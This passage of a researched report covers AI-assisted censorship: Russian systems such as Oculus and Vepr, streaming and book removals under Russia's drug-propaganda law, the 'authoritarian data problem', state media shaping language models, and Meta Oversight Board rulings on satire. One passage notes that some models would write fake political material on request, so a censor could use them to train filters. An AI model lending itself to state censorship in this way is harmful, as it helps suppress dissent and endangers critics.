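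Demonstrations in 2022 were less ambitious. In February, officials showed a prototype that recognised cut wrists, banned symbols, a masked person and people riding on the outside of trains. They showed no results for protests, although these were the main target in internal presentations. Researchers at the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, who had studied how to build Oculus, presented a neural network that identified NATO's emblem as a symbol of the criminal underworld. The emblem is a four-pointed compass rose, and Russian career criminals traditionally wear tattoos of eight-pointed stars, which may explain the mistake. One mistake doesn't show how often the network was wrong, but the researchers had presumably chosen their examples to impress.

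Understanding a meme also takes much more than recognising an emblem. The centre planned to finish research on memes, comics and posters in 2024, and it acknowledged in its documents that the task required knowledge of recent events, political views and other memes.

In August 2022 a company with no record of government contracts won the job of building Oculus for about 58 million roubles by that December, a deadline that experts called impossible. The following February the centre announced that Oculus was running, according to DFRLab's *Russia takes next step in domestic internet surveillance* (2023). It claimed that the system would analyse more than 200,000 images and videos a day, whereas staff had checked about 200 by hand. It gave no accuracy figures with this claim. The centre hoped that Oculus would also recognise hand-drawn material by 2025, so the first version may well have missed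 a hand-drawn crab.

### Vepr, a system for predicting discontent

Vepr ("boar") was meant to collect news and social media posts, identify "points of information tension" (topics that might provoke a public reaction), and forecast how they would spread. The results would go to the security services. The centre also planned a network of fake accounts to read posts in closed groups.

IStories published a list of 101 topics that employees were already compiling reports on, and Vepr was to take over many of them. The list includes Putin's health, criticism of Russian healthcare and the "cowardice of modern Cossacks". In a 500-page study for the project, the Moscow institute added "offensive art stunts" and collecting one's own nail clippings.

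In the leaked files, Vepr was still a plan, due for completion by the end of 2024. A machine learning specialist who sat on the centre's expert council told IStories that such forecasts were less accurate than flipping a coin. The specialist thought mass censorship by AI was possible in theory but far too expensive, because several hundred badly paid moderators could do the job.

A later leak somewhat supports this scepticism. The Federal Security Service (FSB) ordered a system called PAUK ("spider") to collect news from websites and Telegram channels and let officers query it through a chatbot. Feoktistov and Koroleva (2026) report in *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* that the contractor never delivered a working version and gave up in the autumn of 2025. PAUK and Vepr had different customers and builders, so PAUK's failure is only weak evidence about Vepr.

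### What the regulator uses now

Roskomnadzor's head, Andrei Lipov, has said that AI cut the time needed to detect prohibited material from 48 hours to 6, according to www1.ru's *RKN to Force AI to Filter Internet Traffic* (2026), which describes both Oculus and Vepr as in use. His figure measures speed, not accuracy, and isn't broken down by type of material, such as drug advertisements or political cartoons. *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), a study by the Polish research institute OSW, finds that the agency increasingly uses AI to look for banned topics and nonconformist comments. Roskomnadzor has confirmed experiments with neural networks and large language models, according to the press freedom group RSF. No public test shows whether any of these systems can recognise irony or allegory.

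Roskomnadzor blocked 1.289 million web pages in 2025, 59% more than in 2024, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Blocks Record 1.3M Web Pages in 2025* (2026). Drugs accounted for 229,300 of them and LGBTQ+ themes for 170,300. These totals don't show how many of the pages were found by software, or whether any contained coded criticism.

By November 2026, Roskomnadzor had spent 2.27 billion roubles on a system that uses machine learning to filter internet traffic. Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026) reports that the system uses a Russian-made model and supplements the filtering equipment already installed on operators' networks. In January, when the agency was still planning the system, telecoms analyst Leonid Konik expected machine learning to let the agency block material based on its words and sentences and find people who had quoted that material.

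By November, Konik was describing a more modest system. He told The Moscow Times (*Роскомнадзор потратил 2 миллиарда рублей на ИИ для блокировок VPN и контента*, 2026) that the agency was using a neural network to analyse "signatures", traffic patterns that reveal which service someone is using. Another expert, Dmitry Kuteinikov, thought its main task was to spot VPNs, the tools people use to get around blocks. Both accounts are more plausible than a filter that analyses lyrics, because encryption hides the content of most web traffic from equipment on the network. The system can still make a banned song harder to hear, without understanding it, by blocking the VPN a listener needs to reach it. Kuteinikov expects it to block some companies' private networks and cloud services by mistake.

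### Yandex Music and the government's orders

Yandex Music publishes the rules for its own checks, which it wrote with the Music Industry Association. The rules cover violence, discrimination, and shocking or adult material, but have no category for criticism of the government. Their ban on praising "extremist groups" could still catch political songs, since Russian courts have given that label to Navalny's organisations.

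Yandex's software uses machine learning and computer vision to decide the clearest cases, and moderators handle the rest. Listeners can also report tracks. Yandex can add an age label to a track, stop recommending it, lower it in search results or block it. The company says it allows for genre and artistic style, and an uploader can edit a rejected track and submit it again. If a song disappears from recommendations, the musician may have trouble finding out that Yandex restricted it.

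Most political removals seem to result from government demands. Yandex Music removed more than 14,000 items at the request of state agencies between January 2022 and March 2025, according to Re: Russia. State agencies, rather than Yandex's algorithms, selected these items, which included songs, videos, album covers and podcasts.

The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe separately counted removed songs by popular artists. It found 8 cases in 2022 and 2023 together, 43 in 2024 and 36 in the first nine months of 2025. These figures show that the authorities have turned to well-known music, but total removals may not have risen. Yandex Music alone removed 4,333 items on government orders in the first nine months of 2023, an average of about 480 a month, compared with roughly 320 a month over the rest of the period.

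The reasons for removing songs have changed too. Meduza reported that in 2023 the authorities most often cited "disinformation" about the army, LGBT "propaganda" or information about suicide. In Novaya Gazeta Europe's count, which is weighted towards later years, more than half of the songs were removed for promoting drugs and about 40% for political statements.

Some of the first songs removed had political meanings that software might have missed. Russian Life (2023) lists one of them, "This Will Pass", which the punk band Pornofilmy dedicated to the Moscow protests of 2019. The authorities had other ways to find such songs. Officials in the presidential administration keep lists of unwelcome musicians, so a singer's name may matter more than the lyrics. Activists also complain about particular releases. The rap group Kasta, which left Russia in 2022, released an album called *News of the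 Foreign Rap*, presumably a joke about the rappers' exile, and four days later a pro-Kremlin veterans' group demanded an investigation. Yandex Music blocked the album with a notice that it was unavailable "due to the request of Roskomnadzor", according to RFE/RL. It isn't known whether the complaint prompted the request or whether software played any part.

### A song without words

Yandex Music is also the most popular streaming service in Belarus. In spring 2025 it removed "Hramadzianin" ("Citizen") by the Belarusian band Leibonik and its album, *Tam* ("There"), without warning. The song did not use coded language. One verse wishes that Russian soldiers who drive to Kyiv at night get home without their eyes, and that a boy from beyond the Urals hugs his mother but leaves his legs in a tank near Sumy.

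Nasha Niva's *Yandex Music removed Leibonik's album due to censorship* suggests that these lines were the reason, but Yandex doesn't seem to have explained the removal. The lines could have broken the company's rules on violence as well as Russian law. It is unknown whether software flagged the song, an employee chose to remove it or a government demanded its removal.

The band's singer, Sergey Bashlykevich, uploaded the album again as the "*Tut*" ("Here") edition, with an instrumental version in place of the missing song. The instrumental works like the blank columns that censored newspapers used to leave where an article had been. Listeners who know the words can sing them. A filter that checks lyrics would find none. Software trained to recognise different versions of a song might well match it to the original, but to act on that match, the service would have to treat a flute melody as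 forbidden.

### Irony is no defence

On 1 March 2026 Russia widened its definition of "drug propaganda". The ban now also covers presenting drug use as acceptable, attractive or advantageous, and portraying other illegal dealings in drugs as normal. Meduza's *Russia redefines ‘drug propaganda’ and enforces ‘traditional values’* (2026) reports an exception for art and literature where the drug reference is an "integral part of the artistic concept". Such works must carry a health warning unless they came out before 1 August 1990, and the exception doesn't apply to all of the new prohibitions. The law sets no criteria for judging artistic necessity. Companies face fines of up to 1.5 million roubles (about $20,000), and a repeat offence can bring up to two years in prison.

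Record companies began warning musicians months earlier. The BBC obtained several of their memos, and BB.LV's *References to Drugs in Russian Songs Will Fall Under the Law* summarises the BBC's findings. Lawyers at the Russian office of Believe, a global music distributor, told artists that "even 'irony' or 'metaphor' can be considered a violation". They gave sample lyrics, which musicians suspect the lawyers invented to avoid drawing attention to real songs. The lawyers thought the line "address - park, bench by the river" resembled directions to a hidden package of drugs, which is how Russian dealers often deliver. In another sample, a doctor prescribes the singer "white" and the singer becomes a genius like Picasso, which the lawyers interpreted as a claim that drugs make people creative.

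The lawyers were looking for coded language, which rappers do use, but a lyric about meeting on a bench by a river may simply describe a couple's date. A cautious company that applies the memo's reasoning will remove love songs. The music label of the telecoms company MTS gave an example of the "only permitted option", a line telling listeners that drugs are evil and they should never use them, but even that line would need a warning label.

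Software has difficulty screening satire because it has to work out, for example, whether a singer is mocking drug dealers or approves of them. Under this rule, irony is no defence, so the software only has to find a reference to drugs. Like China's campaign against obscure language, the rule suits automation because it makes the speaker's meaning irrelevant.

The effects went well beyond tracks that the authorities had complained about. Rappers hurried to rewrite lyrics and withdraw old songs in the weeks before the law took effect. The opinion article *Russia's Censorship Laws Are Killing Its Pop Culture* (The Moscow Times, 2026) says the music industry responded immediately by editing and removing songs en masse on streaming platforms. Artists and companies made these changes in advance, so counts of government orders don't include them.

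### Pushkin's health warning

LitRes, Russia's leading e-book service, withdrew about 4,500 titles, roughly 0.5% of its catalogue, and flagged another 400 or so as risky. Its director, Sergey Anuryev, called this a precaution and admitted that many of the withdrawn books didn't directly break the law, Novaya Gazeta Europe reported. He didn't expect a "wave of fines". LitRes took the books down without an order for each one, and it isn't publicly known whether software chose them.

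After Russia's law against "drug propaganda" took effect, platforms put drug warnings on literary classics. The Moscow Times' *Russian Platforms Label Pushkin, Gogol Classics Under ‘Drug Propaganda’ Law* lists a collection of Pushkin's poems, Gogol's "The Nose" and "The Overcoat", Turgenev's *Fathers and Sons* and some of Tolstoy's stories for children. All of these writers died long before 1990, and a senior member of parliament had promised that the law wouldn't affect the classics. Mikhail Bulgakov's *The White Guard* also got a warning, although the only morphine in it is for a wounded man's pain.

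The newspaper suggests that a single mention of a drug or a mistake by automated software may be to blame in some cases, but nobody has established which. Software is a plausible cause, because a person who knew the law would probably have remembered the date rule. But a shop assistant searching for "opium" could have made the same mistake. Publishers often print "The Nose" and "The Overcoat" in one volume with Gogol's "Nevsky Prospekt", whose hero takes opium, so a label meant for the volume may have ended up on the other stories.

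People certainly had a part in some of the odd labels. The Russian Book Union, a trade body, keeps a list of books that need warnings, and it added biographies of Bulgakov and the singer Vladimir Vysotsky, both of whom had been addicted to morphine. It also listed translations of Remarque and Steinbeck published after 1990. None of the Pushkin or Gogol volumes had been on the union's earlier list, which also suggests that the platforms used some method of their own.

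### A surname and a book about slugs

At the Moscow book fair in September 2025, Vladimir Grigoryev, an official at the digital ministry, announced that the state was building an AI program to check books for drug propaganda. According to Meduza's *Russian authorities create AI tool to censor books for ‘drug propaganda’*, publishers would run a manuscript through the program before publication and then consult an editor about the results. Grigoryev promised that the program would flag only instructions on how to make, find or distribute drugs.

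A neural network then flagged the surname of the writer Denis Dragunsky. Yevgeny Kapyev, the head of the publisher Eksmo, said the software had found the word "drug" in it. In Cyrillic the surname begins with *драг*, which is how a Russian would spell the English word "drug" by ear, but the name comes from the word for a dragoon. Keyword filters are known for finding forbidden words inside innocent ones, but it is surprising that a neural network did so.

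Accounts differ on whose network flagged the surname. Meduza's *Biographies of Bulgakov and Vysotsky to be labeled* attributes the error to the state's program. But Eksmo's group also uses AI to check manuscripts, so the publisher's software may have been responsible. If the state's tool flagged the surname, it was doing something quite different from what Grigoryev had promised, since a surname contains no instructions for making or finding drugs.

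Publishers also use AI to look for "LGBT propaganda". Viktor Kovylin edits *Batrachospermum*, a popular science magazine that translated a book about the sex lives of animals. He said the publisher's legal check, which used AI, flagged neutral descriptions of same-sex behaviour and of snails, slugs and flatworms, many of which are both male and female. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, the publisher treated such descriptions as propaganda unless they expressed disgust or criticism. It also objected to "non-traditional genitalia", such as the modified arm a male octopus uses to transfer sperm. The editors had to contest the findings or rewrite "half the book".

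Kovylin didn't name the publisher. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe, it was probably part of the Eksmo-AST group, which published the magazine's earlier books. The software may have misapplied the law, or it may have followed its instructions exactly, since a rule that treats neutral description as approval forbids an impartial account of a slug if applied literally. A human lawyer might have seen that this was absurd, but the publisher had legal reasons to be careful and passed the objections on to the editors.

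## Does repression deprive the censor's models of training data?

Engineers need examples of dissent to train software to detect it, but frightened people express little dissent. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". His experiment suggests that the problem seriously weakens a classifier trained on posts from a Chinese social network. Large language models should be affected much less, because they learn from text written all over the world and can apply a written rule, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with one.

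### How silence weakens a classifier

Suppose 2,000 users of a Chinese platform would criticise a lockdown if they felt safe. After some well-publicised arrests, 1,800 of them keep quiet, praise the government or switch to code. The platform's engineers now have open criticism from only 200 users to train a classifier on. Those users are unusually reckless and may not write like everyone else.

The other users' posts can also add errors to the classifier's training data. Insincere praise gets labeled as sincere. If reviewers miss a coded complaint, they label it harmless, which trains the classifier to treat the code as harmless too.

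Censorship deprives a platform of training data mainly by changing what people write. A platform can keep a copy of a post it deletes and use it as a labelled example of forbidden speech, and Baidu already trains its system on its reviewers' decisions. But a platform can't collect a post that its author was too scared to write. Anyone who copies the public site from outside misses the deleted posts as well.

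The classifier should do worst in a crisis, when people are angry enough to stop hiding their views and write large numbers of posts unlike those in its training data. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, connects this with an older dilemma, that rulers who silence their citizens also lose track of what those citizens think and may be taken by surprise, as East Germany's were before the Berlin Wall fell.

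### Ten million posts from Weibo

Yang's conference paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* is the most recent version of the research. Its abstract reports that a model censors less accurately as repression increases, especially during political crises, and that more data can't easily fix this. Yang reported the same findings in a 2023 draft, "The Digital Dictator's Dilemma", whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Neither abstract gives a figure for the loss of accuracy.

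Farrell's article and *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*, a post by the writer Cory Doctorow on the blog Pluralistic, describe the experiment in the draft. Yang collected 10 million posts, which Farrell says came from Weibo. They date from the start of the pandemic, before the authorities required platforms to censor certain posts about it, so Yang treated them as a fair record of what people thought. He also obtained a model that a Chinese social media company, which neither account names, used to score posts for political sensitivity. He used it to identify which of the posts a platform would censor today.

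Yang then simulated repression by varying how many users censored themselves or lied about their views. The more users did this, the less accurate the censorship model became. It was least accurate in a simulated crisis, where users suddenly wrote what they thought but the model had learned from posts written during years of caution. Adding more posts from the censored platform made a negligible difference, since these had the same gaps.

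Simulating repression isolates its effect, but real people may hide their views in ways the simulation doesn't capture. Users also had some reason to be afraid when they produced the starting data. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the virus, and his case soon became famous. If some users were already holding back, the experiment probably understates the damage that self-censorship does.

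A bigger limitation for coded speech is that the experiment seems to have measured accuracy against the company's model. If that model missed a pun about the lockdown, the experiment would have counted the pun as harmless. The results are therefore evidence about criticism that existing software can already recognise.

Repression may even give a censor more examples of coded speech. People who can't write "censor" write "river crab" instead, and once a reviewer works out the joke, the platform has a labelled example that it would never have got from a country where people complain openly. Law thinks that coded language deprives the censor's models of training data, but this is true only of codes that reviewers miss.

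Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, examined an automated censorship product that a leading Chinese internet company sells, and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. A shortage of training examples could explain the difference, but so could a change in the human censors' instructions that never reached the software. Cao and colleagues think the product's main strength is profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. Self-censorship may weaken profiling less, because profiling depends less on recognising any particular post.

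In response to the blank-paper protests of November 2022, the regulator told companies to hire more human censors, which also fits Yang's prediction about crises. But a sudden rise in posts would have required more staff even if the software had worked as well as ever. A platform can also respond to a crisis by lowering the threshold for removal, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes cycles in which the Chinese authorities tighten controls too far and then have to loosen them.

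### How much do foreign posts help?

Yang's abstract and Law's essay appear to disagree about how useful data from freer countries is to censors. Yang writes that "the existence of the free world can help boost AI's ability to censor". Law calls imported data "only partially useful" and says that, in simulations, it doesn't make up for the bias in domestic data.

Both are right because they make different comparisons. When Yang added posts by Chinese-speaking users of Twitter (now X), the model became significantly more accurate than one trained only on the self-censored Weibo posts. But in Pluralistic, Doctorow described the improved model as still "wildly inaccurate" compared with one trained on the full, uncensored set. Without the figures, it is hard to know how much of the gap the Twitter posts closed.

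The remaining gap isn't surprising. China blocks Twitter, so its Chinese-speaking users either live abroad or get around the block, and they probably care about different things from the average Weibo user. They also have less need to write in code. Law adds that a government can't easily pay foreigners to write the missing examples, because they don't know the slang. This is a minor obstacle for China, where platforms already hire low-paid graduates who know it.

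### Does the problem affect language models?

Yang argued in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024) that better algorithms, more computing power and more data could not solve the authoritarian data problem. Large language models seriously challenge that view because they get round the shortage of training data in three ways.

Their training text already includes much of what Weibo lacks, such as memoirs of the 1989 protests, exile newspapers and articles explaining Chinese puns to foreigners. Before the censor starts work, the developer has in effect added far more foreign data than Yang took from Twitter.

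A language model can also work from a written rule, like the prompt in the leaked Chinese dataset. This matters most in a crisis, because a traditional classifier needs new labelled posts and retraining before it can recognise a new subject, whereas an employee can add a sentence to a prompt in minutes. Somebody still has to notice the new subject and decide that it is forbidden.

Finally, a model can generate the missing examples, as one did for Yu and colleagues' Chinese chatbot filter. Some models would refuse to help a censor write fake dissent, though for other reasons. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports tests by Meta's independent Oversight Board in which Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi. But Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for political material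 about any country, so a censor could use one of them instead.

Gemini 3.1 Pro coped well with the new riddles in the test by Hu and colleagues, so Law's claim that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read" is too strong for the best current models. But the Chinese models coped poorly, and a Chinese platform would most likely use a Chinese model. Newer Chinese models will probably narrow that gap, but for now a new pun may be safer on Weibo than Gemini's score suggests.

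Margaret Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship and has worked with Yang, suggests in an interview with Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that a government could instead end up with a poor censor because it has censored the model itself. When she has used DeepSeek, it has refused to analyse Chinese legal documents or got things wrong.

How much this would hamper a censor depends on where the censorship is. In the same interview, the political scientist Jennifer Pan describes asking DeepSeek about tickets for a section of the Great Wall. When Mao Zedong came up, the whole conversation vanished. The app does that sort of deletion, so a platform running the model on its own computers can leave it out. If the developer has trained the model to avoid a subject, the platform may have to retrain it. A model is hardest to repair if it never learned about the subject because the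 developer removed material on it from the training text. A censor can put the missing facts in the prompt, but only the facts that somebody thinks to include.

Yang has extended his research to newer models. In his dissertation, *Automating Autocracy*, he uses experiments on commercial AI systems and open-source language models, and concludes that authoritarian politics both enhance and constrain AI's usefulness for repression. That seems to describe the present situation better than the title of his conference paper does.

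### State media in the training text

The web text that language models learn from also includes a lot of censored and government-written material, especially in Chinese. In *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt searched Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages often used to train models, for 326 sites that follow Chinese censorship rules. They found pages from 325 of them. In 2024 Yang counted over 27 million entries in Baidu Baike, a censored online encyclopedia, and 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia, which China blocks.

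The strongest evidence that state-scripted news changes models comes from a 2026 study in *Nature* by Hannah Waight, Yang, Roberts and others. According to Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), such news was 41 times as common as Chinese Wikipedia entries in a major open training dataset. The researchers then further trained Meta's Llama 2 13B, which had seen little or no Chinese state media, on 6,400 examples of this news. Osmonbekov reports that almost 80% of the time, the retrained model's answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original's. After 64,000 examples, the model described China as democratic, though the original had called it an autocracy.

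The team couldn't retrain the leading commercial models, so it asked them the same political questions in Chinese and English. GPT-4o's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer in 84% of cases, and Claude Opus's was in 88.2%. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) found a difference in the same direction in all 11 models it tested, wherever their developers were based, but describes this as an association, not a proven effect of the training data.

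Ahmed and colleagues made a neater comparison by keeping the language the same and changing only the script. Mainland China uses simplified characters, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. They asked seven Western models, in each script, to "tell me about" hundreds of censored terms and imprisoned dissidents, with ordinary nouns as a control. They also trained a classifier on Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia to tell censored text from uncensored text. In a test on news articles, it correctly separated Chinese state media from the Chinese edition of *The New York Times* 91% of the time.

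The study found some sign of bias in every model, but its measures often disagreed. With prompts in Chinese, the classifier judged more answers to be censored in simplified characters than in traditional ones for GPT-4o, two Gemini models and Llama 3.2. For the two Claude models, it flagged almost none of the simplified answers but a substantial share of the traditional ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Together, the models also refused more prompts in traditional characters (9,835) than in simplified (7,850). Llama's answers differed between scripts even for ordinary nouns, so something other than censorship may explain part of its result.

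All these tests measure what models write, but a censor needs to know what they can detect. An example from Ahmed and colleagues suggests that the two can differ. When asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority, but when asked in traditional characters, it described camps and genocide. The model had learned the account that Beijing forbids but gave it in only one script. A censor could prompt the model to look for that account, and a model trained heavily on official language might be rather good at detecting departures from it.

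State-written text could still make a model worse at detecting irony. Chinese dissidents often mock official phrases by repeating them, which is how "harmony" became a joke. If most examples of these phrases in a model's training data come from newspapers that use them sincerely, the model may classify a sarcastic post as loyal. This is only a guess, because none of these studies tested it.

The original data problem is probably most serious in small languages, where little text from abroad fills the gaps. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the Uyghur text in web data. Uyghurs abroad write some of the rest, but a model has far less Uyghur dissent to learn from than Chinese dissent. That scarcity gives Uyghur speakers little protection if a platform responds by hiring human reviewers or restricting the language altogether.

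### Should Chinese users abroad write plainly?

Law advises Chinese people on Western platforms to write as plainly as possible and avoid the homophones and wordplay common inside China. Otherwise, he argues, the government can collect their posts and use them to train its censorship software to recognise codes.

Yang's experiment gives a reason to doubt this. Farrell explains that the Twitter posts improved the model because they contained dangerous language that people on Weibo no longer used. Chinese platforms already have many codes from their own users, and reviewers who can decode them. They are short of open criticism, which people who follow Law's advice would supply. Plain writing can even help a model decode veiled writing, because the model must learn a complaint before it can recognise allusions to it.

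One person's choice to write in code or plainly makes almost no difference to the training data, because so much Chinese text is already online. Audience and safety are better reasons for choosing a style. A plain post reaches readers who don't know the code, including most foreigners. But Chinese police have detained people for posts on Twitter, so someone who lives in China or has family there may need the code for protection more than they need to keep it out of a dataset.

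An explanation of a code helps a censor more than another example of its use. A model can learn from one article about "rice rabbit" what the emoji mean, why feminists chose them and which hashtag they replaced. A new code should last longer if its users don't explain it in public, but it will also take longer to reach the people it is meant for.

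## How do global platforms handle satire, protest songs and political art?

Meta, YouTube and TikTok ban threats, hate speech and support for terrorists, among other things. Unlike Chinese and Russian regulators, they don't set out to protect governments from mockery. When they remove satire or protest art, it is usually because a person or a program has mistaken it for banned content. Sometimes they act because the police or a court told them about it.

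The best record of such mistakes comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds but does not control. Users can take a case to the Board after losing an appeal to Meta. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on a post but can reject its wider recommendations. The Board hears few cases and picks them because they raise difficult questions, so its decisions are useful for understanding how errors happen but not for estimating how common they are. YouTube and TikTok have no similar body, and outsiders know much less about individual removals there.

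| Work | Literal reading | Intended meaning | Who or what removed it | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of a Colombian police crest | Support for a criminal group, or incitement | The police are brutal | Hash matching, after a reviewer's mistake | Overturned, 2022 |
| "Two buttons" meme about Turkey | Armenians were terrorists who deserved their fate | Turkey's excuses contradict each other | Moderators, after a user's report | Overturned by a majority, 2021 |
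| Post about Peru's president | "We" will hang him | Congress should suspend him | Not known | Overturned, after Meta had restored the post |
| Cartoon and slogan against Iran's leader | Death to Khamenei | Down with Khamenei | A moderator, after a user's report | Overturned, 2023 |
| Clip of a British drill song | A threat of gang violence | Probably boasting, as the genre expects | Meta's specialists after a police request, then hash matching for copies | Overturned, 2022 |

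### A wrong entry in the bank

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia against a police killing, a Facebook user there posted a cartoon version of the national police crest. It shows three officers with raised batons kicking and beating someone on the ground, next to a book and a pencil, with words including "Bolillo y Pata" ("Baton and Kick"). No user reported the post. Meta's software removed it 16 months later, when it had three views, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

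Meta keeps banks of digital fingerprints for different kinds of forbidden image. It can set each bank to delete matches, cover them with a warning or leave them alone, and can check old posts as well as new uploads. A human reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank for images linked to criminal organisations. Meta told the Board that two reviewers must agree before an image is added to this type of bank, so either two people misread the cartoon or the safeguard failed.

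The software searched for copies of one picture and found them, possibly without error. Every removal was still wrong, because the picture should not have been on the list of images to remove.

Of the people whose copies of the cartoon were removed, 215 appealed and 210 won. Each successful appeal restored one post but left the fingerprint in the bank, so the software could still remove other copies. Meta had an alert for images with many successful appeals, and it went off at about the time the software removed this post. A month later, when the Board asked about the case, the cartoon was still in the bank. The Board couldn't say how many copies had been removed in total because Meta had checked the number but wouldn't allow its publication.

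The user whose case reached the Board had appealed to Meta and lost. Meta dropped the claim about criminal organisations but decided instead that the cartoon was incitement. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

### A choice of two buttons

The "two buttons" meme shows a sweating cartoon character who has to choose between two red buttons, usually with contradictory labels. In December 2020, a Facebook user in the United States posted a version with a Turkish flag in place of the character's face. One label dismissed the Armenian Genocide as a lie, and the other called the victims terrorists who had deserved it. The meme portrays the Turkish government as contradicting itself by denying the genocide while also claiming that the victims deserved it.

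After a user in Sri Lanka reported the meme, one moderator judged it to be hate speech and another found that it broke a rule against mocking victims. Facebook removed it under the second rule, then switched to the hate speech rule on appeal without telling the person who had posted it. The Oversight Board's *"Two buttons" meme* also shows that the button denying the genocide broke no rule, because Facebook banned denial only of the Holocaust. Facebook objected to the label on the other button, which the meme was ridiculing.

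Facebook argued that the sweating character could be condemning or embracing the two statements. Most of the Board disagreed, because the format exists to expose contradictions and the user had added a "thinking face" emoji, which people often use sarcastically. A minority thought the user might sincerely hold these views. They accepted that satire can be ambiguous, but thought it should be clear whether its target is the Turkish government or the Armenians. The majority thought satire would lose some of its effect if people had to say they were being satirical.

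The Board split over this meme even with input from outside researchers and 23 public comments. Engineers who train a classifier on satire need a correct label for each example, and the label for this meme would depend on whom they asked.

### "Death to" and "we will hang"

In July 2022, days before an official Iranian celebration of compulsory hijab, a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader. In the cartoon, his beard turns into a fist gripping a blindfolded woman with a chain round her ankle. The caption included the phrase *marg bar*, aimed at Khamenei and his government. The phrase literally means "death to", but Iranian protesters commonly use it to mean "down with".

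The Oversight Board's *Iran protest slogan* (2023) shows that the moderator who removed the post was following Meta's instructions. Meta generally allowed people to wish death on someone because it assumed they were exaggerating. But its unpublished guidance made an exception for "high-risk" people, including heads of state, and required moderators to remove "death to" statements about them whatever the context. The rule was meant to prevent assassinations, but it also gave Khamenei more protection from a slogan than an ordinary Iranian would have had. Because moderators had to ignore context, human review worked much like a keyword filter.

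Meta automatically barred the user from creating posts for seven days and from taking part in groups for 30, and sent no notice of the longer restriction. Software closed the user's appeal before anyone had looked at it. Meta restored the post in August, after the celebration had passed and both restrictions had expired.

The Board didn't want Meta to allow "death to" in every case. It said "marg bar Salman Rushdie" would be quite different, because an Iranian fatwa had called for the novelist's death and people had tried to kill him.

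Explaining a metaphor doesn't always prevent a platform from removing a post. In November 2022, a Peruvian posted that "we" would hang President Pedro Castillo and compared this to the fate of Mussolini. The post called the statement metaphorical and referred to a possible vote in Congress to suspend the president, but Meta removed it as a threat. The Oversight Board's *Metaphorical statement against the president of Peru* doesn't specify whether software or a person made the decision. Congress removed Castillo from office about two weeks after the post appeared. Moderators can't rely on the writer's explanation alone, because someone making a real threat could also call it a metaphor.

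Meta was still making similar mistakes in the summer of 2025. The Oversight Board's *Rhetorical Threats Against Authorities* (2026) covers four posts that Meta removed as threats and later restored. It is unknown whether people or machines removed them. One was an Urdu post about bribery in the Pakistani province of Balochistan. Meta first translated a line of it as a prayer for God to "drown those bastards", and later corrected this to "damn these corrupt and conscienceless officers". A translation error like this can mislead both human reviewers and language models.

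Another of the four was a comment on an art event in which performers played football with a replica of the head of Francisco Franco, the Spanish dictator. The commenter, an Italian, suggested doing the same with "the big bald", meaning Mussolini, and sending his admirers to Piazzale Loreto, the square in Milan where a crowd saw Mussolini's corpse on display in 1945. Meta recognised the square as a reference to violence but decided, after reviewing the comment again, that it put nobody in danger.

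The Oversight Board does uphold penalties when it thinks a threat is real. In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), it agreed with Meta's decision to permanently disable an account that had threatened a journalist with severe violence, though it had concerns about how fairly Meta disables accounts in general.

### A song the police wanted removed

Drill lyrics, like coded political speech, depend on slang and local knowledge. "Secrets Not Safe", a drill track by the British rapper Chinx (OS), isn't a protest song, but its case shows what happens when the police supply the interpretation.

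In January 2022, an Instagram account that promotes British music posted a 21-second clip of the song's video. London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta, asked it to review all content containing the song, and warned of revenge attacks between gangs. The police didn't claim the song was illegal.

Meta's specialists decided that the verse was a veiled threat because it referred to a shooting in 2017. Under Meta's guidance, content counts as a veiled threat only if it includes a suspicious statement, such as a reference to past violence, and someone with local knowledge provides evidence that it could be dangerous. The police had reported the song to Meta and provided the evidence of danger.

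Meta's specialists also misunderstood the slang. They thought "mash" meant cannabis and "bun" meant high, but experts consulted for the Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) said the words meant "gun" and "shot". Meta found a threat even in this milder reading, which suggests that the police warning influenced its decision more than the lyrics did. The Board found no good evidence of a threat. It noted that boasting is normal in drill, and that the whole song was still on streaming services in Britain with no sign that it had caused violence.

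An ordinary moderator had reached the same conclusion much earlier. Meta doesn't usually allow appeals against its specialists' decisions, but a mistake allowed the user to appeal, and the moderator restored the clip. Eight days later the police wrote again, and Meta removed the clip again.

Meta's staff also removed 52 other posts containing the song, then added the clip to a matching bank, which removed another 112 copies by the end of August. One of the 52 posts was on Chinx (OS)'s own account. Removing it pushed the account over the violation limit, so Meta disabled the account. Six months later, an automated process permanently deleted it while the Board was still considering the case.

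The police made 992 requests to social media and streaming companies between June 2021 and May 2022, all about drill music. Companies removed content in 879 cases (89%). Only 28 requests concerned Meta's platforms, and 24 of those succeeded. The Board's ruling gives much lower totals, which the police corrected about six weeks later. Meta's reports on government requests left out cases like this because they counted only removals under local law, and Meta had removed the song under its own rules.

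### "Glory to Hong Kong"

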